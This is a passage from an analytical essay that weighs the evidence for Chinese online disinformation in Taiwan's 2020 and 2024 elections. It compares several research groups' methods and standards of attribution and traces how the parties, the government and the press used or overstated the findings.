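Stanford FSI's researchers monitored social media for five months and found no disinformation they believed they could attribute to the PRC. Most of the suspicious activity appeared to come from highly partisan Taiwanese fan groups. Facebook removed pages and groups during the campaign but did not blame foreign actors. Shen counted 99 groups of Han supporters among those removed, three of them with more than 100,000 members.

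Shen was more suspicious of Han's popularity online. From May 2019 to the day after the election, public Facebook groups carried about 1.5 million posts mentioning Han and 980,000 mentioning Tsai. The Han posts drew about 179 million interactions, against 73 million for Tsai. Shen checked a sample of posts and found that Tsai's supporters were not inflating Han's total. But Han was a populist with very devoted fans, so these numbers could reflect real enthusiasm rather than manufactured support.

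Shen's evidence about individual Facebook accounts varies in strength. Of 72 foreign accounts he examined that were highly active in Taiwanese groups, six, including four Chinese ones, averaged 1,370 comments each in a single group over six months. That is seven or eight comments a day, which is a lot for people who couldn't vote in the election. He also flagged a separate set of 55 accounts that together wrote only 38 comments between January and May 2019, then 7,268 between June and election day. Shen considered this abnormal, but it averages about four comments per account per week, and many ordinary voters start commenting that often during a presidential campaign.

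The researchers also disagreed about Kaohsiung Miss Lin, a YouTube channel critical of Tsai. Stanford FSI considered a sudden jump in its subscribers anomalous. Shen thought ups and downs were normal and worried more about channels that gained subscribers at a suspiciously steady rate. Both readings are plausible, and deciding between them would probably require YouTube's internal data.

The clearest Chinese case on YouTube involved a small channel about Taiwan, where Zhang Xida, a journalist at the state broadcaster China National Radio, attacked Tsai while speaking with a Taiwanese accent. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau made the connection public in October 2019, and the channel stopped uploading videos. It had about 5,900 subscribers in August 2020, according to the Atlantic Council. A much larger channel, Light up the History, had over 256,000 subscribers and spread false claims about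 Tsai, but its links to the Chinese state were unclear. It also attacked Han for wanting to rely on the United States and Japan, which is some evidence against the idea that pro-Beijing channels all supported him.

Evidence of Chinese involvement on Twitter, which few Taiwanese use, was limited. Monaco and colleagues identified a cluster of pro-Beijing accounts that wrote 109,954 tweets in the two months before the vote. About 5% contained a keyword related to Taiwan, and the researchers could not tell whether the users worked for the Chinese state. They could be more confident about the accounts that Twitter itself had attributed to China, but only 9,267 of those accounts' 13.8 million tweets mentioned Taiwan. Twitter also released that data in August and September 2019, before the last months of the campaign.

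The Atlantic Council found no significant evidence of Chinese operations on PTT, where Taiwan AI Labs did its early work on coordinated accounts. It credited the forum's strict rules and its suspension of new registrations after the Osaka affair. Shen, by contrast, wrote that floods of posts and replies had come from four Chinese cities since August 2018, but he did not say how many accounts were involved or whether this continued into the campaign. Closing registration would not have stopped anyone from hijacking old accounts or buying them, and sellers were asking as much as NT$200,000 (about US$6,500) for one.

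### The doctorate claim and other rumours

Both Chinese and Taiwanese figures promoted the false claim that Tsai had faked her doctorate. Zhang Xida's channel questioned the degree in a popular video in September 2019. The London School of Economics confirmed the following month that it had awarded her the degree. J. Michael Cole, a political analyst in Taiwan, told Monaco and colleagues that some of the people behind the claim were suspected to be former DPP sympathisers who thought Tsai was too soft on China.

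The best-documented push came after the election. On 21 February 2020, a petition appeared on the White House website asking the US government to investigate Tsai's degree. Over the next five weeks, Monaco and colleagues found 1,296 posts linking to it in 177 public Facebook groups and pages. Ten groups received 42% of the posts, and nearly all ten had Han's name in their titles. Two accounts produced about half of the petition's Twitter traffic, and their operator also ran matching Facebook accounts. Several Chinese-language newspapers in the United States printed the same appeal. The petition collected 42,347 signatures.

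Monaco and colleagues classed this as a domestic campaign, although one account that promoted the petition was probably Chinese. Discrediting Tsai suited Beijing, so anyone who inferred the organisers' nationality from the message would probably have got it wrong.

There is better evidence that claims of a rigged election began in China. Shen found them in WeChat and Weibo posts from 13 to 18 December 2019, almost a month before the election. Some posts used 做票 for "rig the vote", where Taiwanese writers would use 作票. After the election, the story spread through LINE, YouTube and Facebook. Together, the dates and wording make a Chinese origin fairly likely, but they don't identify who planned it.

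Other rumours about the voting had no clear source. One claimed that slow-drying ink would spoil ballots for Han. Another, which spread the night before the vote, warned that a new strain of SARS had reached Taiwan. Fact-checkers could show these were false, but most had spread as copied text, which left investigators little to trace.

Monaco and colleagues found the clearest signs of mainland authorship in late February and March 2020, when false stories accused Tsai's government of hiding coronavirus deaths. Dozens of accounts wrote the word for "corpse" with one simplified character and one traditional one, an error typical of converting text from mainland script. Chinese Weibo users also boasted about spreading the rumours, but the researchers could not say whether the Chinese government was involved.

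### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | Main data | Conclusion about China | Strongest evidence of a Chinese link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford FSI | Five months of social media monitoring | No attributable disinformation on social media | A state reporter's YouTube channel |
| Monaco and colleagues | Twitter data; 139,538 content farm posts on Facebook | Some Chinese material, clearest after the vote | Twitter's attribution of accounts to the state |
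| Atlantic Council | Facebook, YouTube, PTT, Dcard and Weibo | Pro-Beijing messages with little impact | Company ownership of two Facebook pages |
| Shen | About 320,000 records, including LINE and Chinese platforms | Widespread operations in four modes | Observed planning in Chinese chat groups |

Stanford's team saw mainly public activity on Western platforms, whereas Shen also had messages reported from LINE and posts from inside China, which let him see some stories before they reached Taiwan. Stanford's study also ended in January 2020, so it missed the coronavirus rumours, which are among the joint study's best evidence.

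Stanford and Shen also used different definitions. If a Taiwanese page owner shared a pro-Beijing article because a Malaysian website paid for clicks, Stanford would probably have called this domestic activity, since nothing tied the owner to the Chinese government. Shen could count it as part of the content farm mode. Stanford did find that Beijing's propaganda spread through Taiwanese media, so the two agree more than their headline findings suggest.

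The remaining disagreement is mostly about the standard of proof. Stanford required evidence attributing an operation to the PRC. Shen would infer Chinese involvement from several weaker signs together, such as wording, timing and known political ties. His approach will catch more real operations, including those that Beijing outsources to hide its role, but it will also wrongly flag more people who merely agree with Beijing. The Atlantic Council used both standards. It states in its introduction that China tried to influence the election through coordinated operations, but its data better support the acknowledgment in its findings that little evidence tied the accounts and pages to the Communist Party.

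### Did any of this change votes?

The studies offer very little evidence about the effect on voters. Shen cites an exit poll in which Doublethink Lab found that the most widely spread conspiracy theories had no effect, but negative messages shared in small circles did. He doesn't give the sample size or estimate how many votes changed. It is also hard to separate cause from effect with an exit poll, because people who already disliked Tsai were more likely to believe bad stories about her.

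Shen judged that China gained little for the effort it made in 2020. He thought online messages had worked better in the 2018 local elections because Taiwanese collaborators reinforced them in person. By 2020, he argued, the Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's new anti-infiltration law had made these collaborators less able to help. His explanation is plausible, but he did not measure the effect in either year.

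Doublethink Lab also looked at who believed false stories. Shen told Taiwan FactCheck Center that people in the political middle were the most vulnerable, because they believed false claims from both sides. *Deafening Whispers*, quoted by Hong Kong Free Press, warned that it would be "too hasty" to call China's efforts a failure, since they had left Taiwanese society divided. But Taiwan's parties had been fighting bitterly over China for decades, so it is hard to know how much of the division online manipulation caused.

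Follower and interaction counts were a poor guide to votes. James Soong's Facebook page gained nearly 500,000 followers in four days in December 2019, but he won only about 4% of the vote. Monaco and colleagues thought the surge in followers was unlikely to be organic. Han drew far more interactions than Tsai but lost heavily. The party-list ballot was close enough for a small effect to have mattered, but the researchers did not test for one.

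## How did the press, the parties and the government use such findings?

No known news report, minister, agency or legislator cited Taiwan AI Labs on the 2020 election. *Chinese 'rumors' and 'cyber armies'* (Lee and Blanchard, 2019), a Reuters report on the campaign's disinformation dispute, doesn't mention the lab, and neither do Aspinwall's articles from just before and after the vote. A passing reference on a Chinese-language talk show could have gone unnoticed, but there is no basis for saying that the lab influenced the campaign. The parties relied on court cases, press investigations and a good deal of guesswork when they argued about interference.

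### What the parties said in 2019

The DPP government said that China was attacking Taiwan's democracy. Chiu Chui-cheng, deputy head of the Mainland Affairs Council, told Reuters that Beijing was waging a "perception war" and using organisations in Taiwan to spread fake news. An unnamed official said that a security agency had begun a "special mission" against suspected Chinese attempts to sway votes. Lee and Blanchard quote no checkable evidence from either official. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office denied meddling and called the accusation fake news.

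The KMT replied that the DPP was the real manipulator. Han's spokeswoman, Anne Wang, said that more than 90% of online news attacks were aimed at him and that almost nobody on PTT supported the KMT. She gave no source for the 90% figure. She asked whether Beijing's "cyber army" was too weak, if it was helping her party, or whether the DPP's was stronger. Her argument is weak. PTT's users were mostly young men, and on Facebook posts about Han drew more than twice as many interactions as posts about Tsai. Even if Han had been unpopular everywhere online, Beijing could have tried to help him and failed.

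The KMT had one solid case, the charges against the DPP supporter Slow Yang over the Osaka trolls. On its official Twitter account, the party offered a "reward" for finding him, and the KMT legislator Lai Shyh-bao called Tsai "the commander of all the fake news". The DPP denied any part in the diplomat's death. The charges support the narrower claim that some manipulation came from the DPP's side, but they don't show that the party directed Slow Yang, let alone that the president did.

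The DPP was sometimes just as imprecise about whom it blamed. When a picture spread that supposedly showed a senior DPP official, Lin Fei-fan, dining with the self-described spy Wang Liqiang, the party said the other man was an assistant to a Hong Kong legislator. It then blamed "China-friendly forces", which could mean Chinese agents or just Taiwanese voters who want better relations with Beijing. The Atlantic Council (2020) warned that people were treating China-friendly narratives, and anyone who advanced them, as Chinese in origin, and that this added to a "climate of paranoia and distrust".

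### The Anti-Infiltration Act

In November 2019 the DPP's leader in the legislature, Ker Chien-ming, and two colleagues proposed an Anti-Infiltration Act to counter Chinese interference in Taiwan's politics, including through lobbying and election campaigning. The legislature passed it 67 to 0 on 31 December. Every KMT member boycotted the vote, and protesters rallied outside. The DPP held 68 of the 113 seats, enough to pass the bill alone.

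The DPP argued that Beijing was exploiting Taiwan's openness by working through local intermediaries. Tsai promised that the law would not affect harmless exchanges with China, or media that took no money from the Communist Party. The KMT called the law a threat to democracy. Critics pointed out that it did not clearly specify who would investigate suspected cases, which is a serious gap because a governing party could use the law against its opponents.

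The act helped Tsai in the campaign. According to The Ballot, it let her present herself as Taiwan's defender, and the KMT's opposition to it made that party easy to portray as too close to Beijing. But Tsai did not sign it until 15 January 2020, four days after the election, according to Yu. The authorities could not have used it against anyone during the campaign, although the prospect of it may have deterred some people.

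Findings like the lab's later ones would be of limited use in enforcing such a law, because a prosecutor would need to show who was behind an activity, and matching behaviour among accounts does not establish that.

### Police summonses and broadcasting fines

The police could already use the Social Order Maintenance Act against people who posted false information, because it penalises spreading rumours that "undermine public order and peace". In May 2018, 19 legislators tried to extend it explicitly to fake news, but the proposal failed after wide criticism. The police used the existing wording instead, and Yu reports that charges rose in 2019 and 2020.

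In July 2019 a man got into trouble with the police for sharing a meme that falsely accused Tsai's government of spending millions on her official residence. Days before the election, the university professor Su Hung-dah said he had received a police notice after posting a video that accused the DPP of trying to destroy the National Palace Museum, which holds artefacts that the KMT brought from China. Aspinwall mentions no alleged link to China in either case.

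All the summonses Aspinwall knew of went to people whose views conflicted with the government's. This looks bad for the DPP, but it does not prove bias, because the KMT had good reason to publicise such cases and government supporters who were summoned might have kept quiet. A full list of cases would help show whether there was bias.

The government's stated policy was more careful. Kao explains in *Taiwan's Response to Disinformation* that a cabinet team defined disinformation by its malice, falsehood and harm. The team planned to respond by helping citizens identify false claims, debunking them, containing their spread and punishing those responsible. The definition guided officials but was not legally binding. Kao credits the courts with protecting free expression in many of their decisions. A police summons can still frighten someone into silence before a judge sees the case.

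The act's history made matters worse, because although it dates from 1991, four years after martial law ended, it replaced a law on police offences that was in force under martial law. Han and other KMT candidates called the summonses "green terror", after the DPP's party colour and the White Terror. The comparison was greatly exaggerated, as the White Terror was decades of deadly martial law under the KMT itself.

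The National Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters, fined the Want Want group's news channel NT$1 million (about US$33,000) in March 2019 for failing to check reports favourable to Han and other KMT mayors. The commission's chair, Nicole Chan, resigned soon afterwards. She told Aspinwall that DPP politicians wanted the commission to punish any station or website they reported for disinformation, and that she did not consider this its job. In November the commission announced an investigation of three broadcasters because Wang Liqiang had said China paid them to disparage the DPP. Investigators later found Wang's claims not credible.

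### Claims without proof

Aspinwall's main criticism, in The Ballot, is that both parties amplified their accusations without proving them. People who questioned the DPP's claims risked being called KMT or Communist cadres, and those who doubted the KMT faced the opposite accusation. He thought the parties' response may have had more effect than the Chinese campaigns. This is a judgement, as he measured neither effect, but it is consistent with Stanford finding no disinformation it could attribute to the PRC.

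Governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. Monaco and colleagues list the privacy of account holders, disagreements over standards of attribution, and the sensitivity of technical data. These reasons don't apply to the Osaka rumour, because the deputy minister who blamed a Shanghai content farm later said he had relied on published reports.

Some later accounts treated the threat as proven and held that Taiwan had defeated it. The Belfer Center's *Combatting and Defeating Chinese Propaganda and Disinformation* (2020) credits the combined efforts of Taiwan's government, civil society and companies with defeating Chinese disinformation. In a foreword to Kao's study, Melissa Newcomb of the National Democratic Institute likewise takes the "successful" election as a sign that these efforts worked. But Tsai had led the polls for months, largely because of events in Hong Kong,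 and would probably have won without these efforts. The DPP's victory is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese campaign failed, just as the party's losses in 2018 were weak evidence that one had succeeded.

The available numbers did not measure foreign interference either. PDIS's *Collaborating for Democracy*, a government column, cites more than 140,000 reports of rumours that users sent to a LINE service, covering over 30,000 different messages. These figures include any message that a user doubted and reported, and many of the messages could have been true, harmless or entirely domestic.

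### The lab's work in the next campaign

By the 2024 election the press was quoting Taiwan AI Labs regularly. Reporters now had account totals and percentages to quote, whereas in 2019 they had mostly politicians' assertions. The lab held a news conference on 27 December 2023 and released more findings in early January, some of them on 10 January, three days before the vote. In March, Tu presented the work to an international audience at Columbia University.

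Politicians' claims still appeared beside the research. Chung reported the lab's findings on coordinated accounts in early January 2024. Under "related news", the same article reported the DPP legislator Lo Chih-cheng's statement that a sex video of him was a deepfake made as part of a Chinese campaign. Lai, the DPP's presidential candidate, added that China would "stop at nothing". Neither man cited the lab, and none of the lab's findings in the article showed who had made the video.

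The Central News Agency (CNA), which publishes Focus Taiwan, was more careful a week later. It reported the lab's claim that troll groups had helped spread footage of Lo and another DPP legislator, but attributed to the two men the claim that AI had generated the footage. Focus Taiwan also covered the lab's finding that troll groups had shared 900 news articles about the mistranslated satellite alert. It noted that the lab had not said what the articles were or whether they were authentic.

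According to the same report, the articles amplified allegations that the DPP government was interfering in the election. The English edition of the lab's weekly report instead states that fake accounts were promoting the government, but this may be a translation error.

### How one finding lost its caveats

The lab's best-known claim is that troll groups echo Chinese state media. At the December news conference, Tu said that both the groups and the state media had shifted their focus that month from the danger of war to the economy and the possible end of a trade agreement with China. The Taipei Times reported this cautiously, writing that the groups "appear" to take cues from Beijing's outlets. It also mentioned the pro-DPP troll group on YouTube.

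Its figures were also mixed. Negative comments about the DPP outnumbered those about the KMT by 14% to 3.1% on Facebook, but only by 22.6% to 19.4% on TikTok, and attacks on the two parties were roughly even on YouTube. As the governing party, the DPP could expect more criticism anyway.

On 10 January, Focus Taiwan reduced the claim to one sentence, in which Tu said that the groups' narratives were becoming more aligned with Chinese state media as the vote approached. It did not mention the pro-DPP group.

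Hung and colleagues then used the lab's data in their study for the Thomson Foundation, a British media charity. They describe one figure, 42.6%, as a share of coordinated comments and take it to indicate "a broad, strategic alignment". The lab's weekly report presents the figure as a similarity score for particular Facebook accounts. The report doesn't explain the calculation, so Hung and colleagues may be right about what the number measures, but a score for a few hundred accounts can't establish a broad alignment.

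Hung and colleagues also claim more about where the trolls came from than their evidence supports. Among the 100 largest groups, 18% on PTT and 9% on Facebook attacked all three presidential candidates. The researchers treat this as a sign that such groups are not Taiwanese, but plenty of Taiwanese voters dislike all the parties. To their credit, they quote fact-checkers who said that links to China are hard to support with solid evidence, and they report that troll accounts wrote only 1.62% of the messages the lab collected in just over a year.

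GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave*, an article for investigative journalists based on a webinar about the study, leaves out both caveats. It quotes the lab's figure that warnings of a Chinese military threat made up 25% of the "echoed content". Without the overall total, 25% sounds very large, but even if everything the troll accounts wrote had echoed state media, it would come to roughly 0.4% of all the messages.

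| Caveat | Taipei Times | Focus Taiwan | Hung and colleagues | GIJN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A leading troll group favoured the DPP | Yes | No | Not in their discussion of state media | No |
| Trolls wrote a small share of messages | No | No | Yes | No |
| Links to China are hard to prove | Partly ("appear") | No | Yes | No |

The two news reports covered different announcements, and Hung and colleagues worked from a later report by the lab, so they were not simply copying one another. But the accounts furthest from the original data gave readers the fewest reasons to doubt it.

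### Who pays for the research, and who checks it

CNA called the lab "government-backed", while another outlet called it a "private research group". The lab's known funding doesn't fully settle which description is right. The difference matters to readers because they can't rerun the analysis and have to trust the lab's choices about which accounts to flag and which narratives to count as Beijing's. A funder with an interest in the answer could influence those choices. Government money wouldn't make a finding false, but it would make independent checking more important.

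Other Taiwanese groups face the same suspicion. For *Fabricating the Facts*, Schneider (2026) interviewed 16 people in 2025, including fact-checkers, analysts and policymakers. Some organisations received hostile messages almost daily, and accusations of secretly serving the DPP were especially common. Fact-checkers generally avoided saying who was behind a false claim, because an accusation could deepen partisan divisions and make people reject the correction. Taiwan AI Labs has named China, which requires stronger evidence than only checking whether a claim is true.

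One of Schneider's analysts described a pattern in which the KMT criticises something the DPP has done, and fake accounts that the analyst believes are linked to the PRC then amplify the criticism. If the analyst is right, the same message can be both a sincere complaint from the opposition and part of a Chinese operation. It would then be wrong for a DPP politician to dismiss it as Chinese propaganda or for a KMT politician to deny any interference.

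Civil society groups have tried to protect themselves by keeping their distance from the state. Summer Chen, chief editor of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Kao that it operated separately from the government to stay independent. The organisation also questioned whether "public-private partnership" described its role. Schneider recommends broader funding, including public money overseen by independent boards, as with public broadcasters. This could reduce dependence on any one donor if the governing party doesn't control the boards.

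Yu, writing for the Taiwan Information Environment Research Center in 2024, urged the government to support such groups without controlling or directly coordinating them. He also recommended transparent procedures for validating government and outside research on foreign manipulation. He said officials and parties should stop making unsubstantiated accusations and keep the subject separate from party competition.

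Outside validation would probably do more for the lab's credibility than a new funding model. The lab could give outside researchers a mix of flagged and ordinary accounts, without saying which were which, and see whether they reached the same verdicts. Doing this privately would protect wrongly flagged users from public accusations. It would also help to disclose who supports the lab's work, as Yu and Schneider do for theirs. Yu states that the US-based International Republican Institute supported his report, and Schneider that Taiwan's foreign ministry financed his fellowship.
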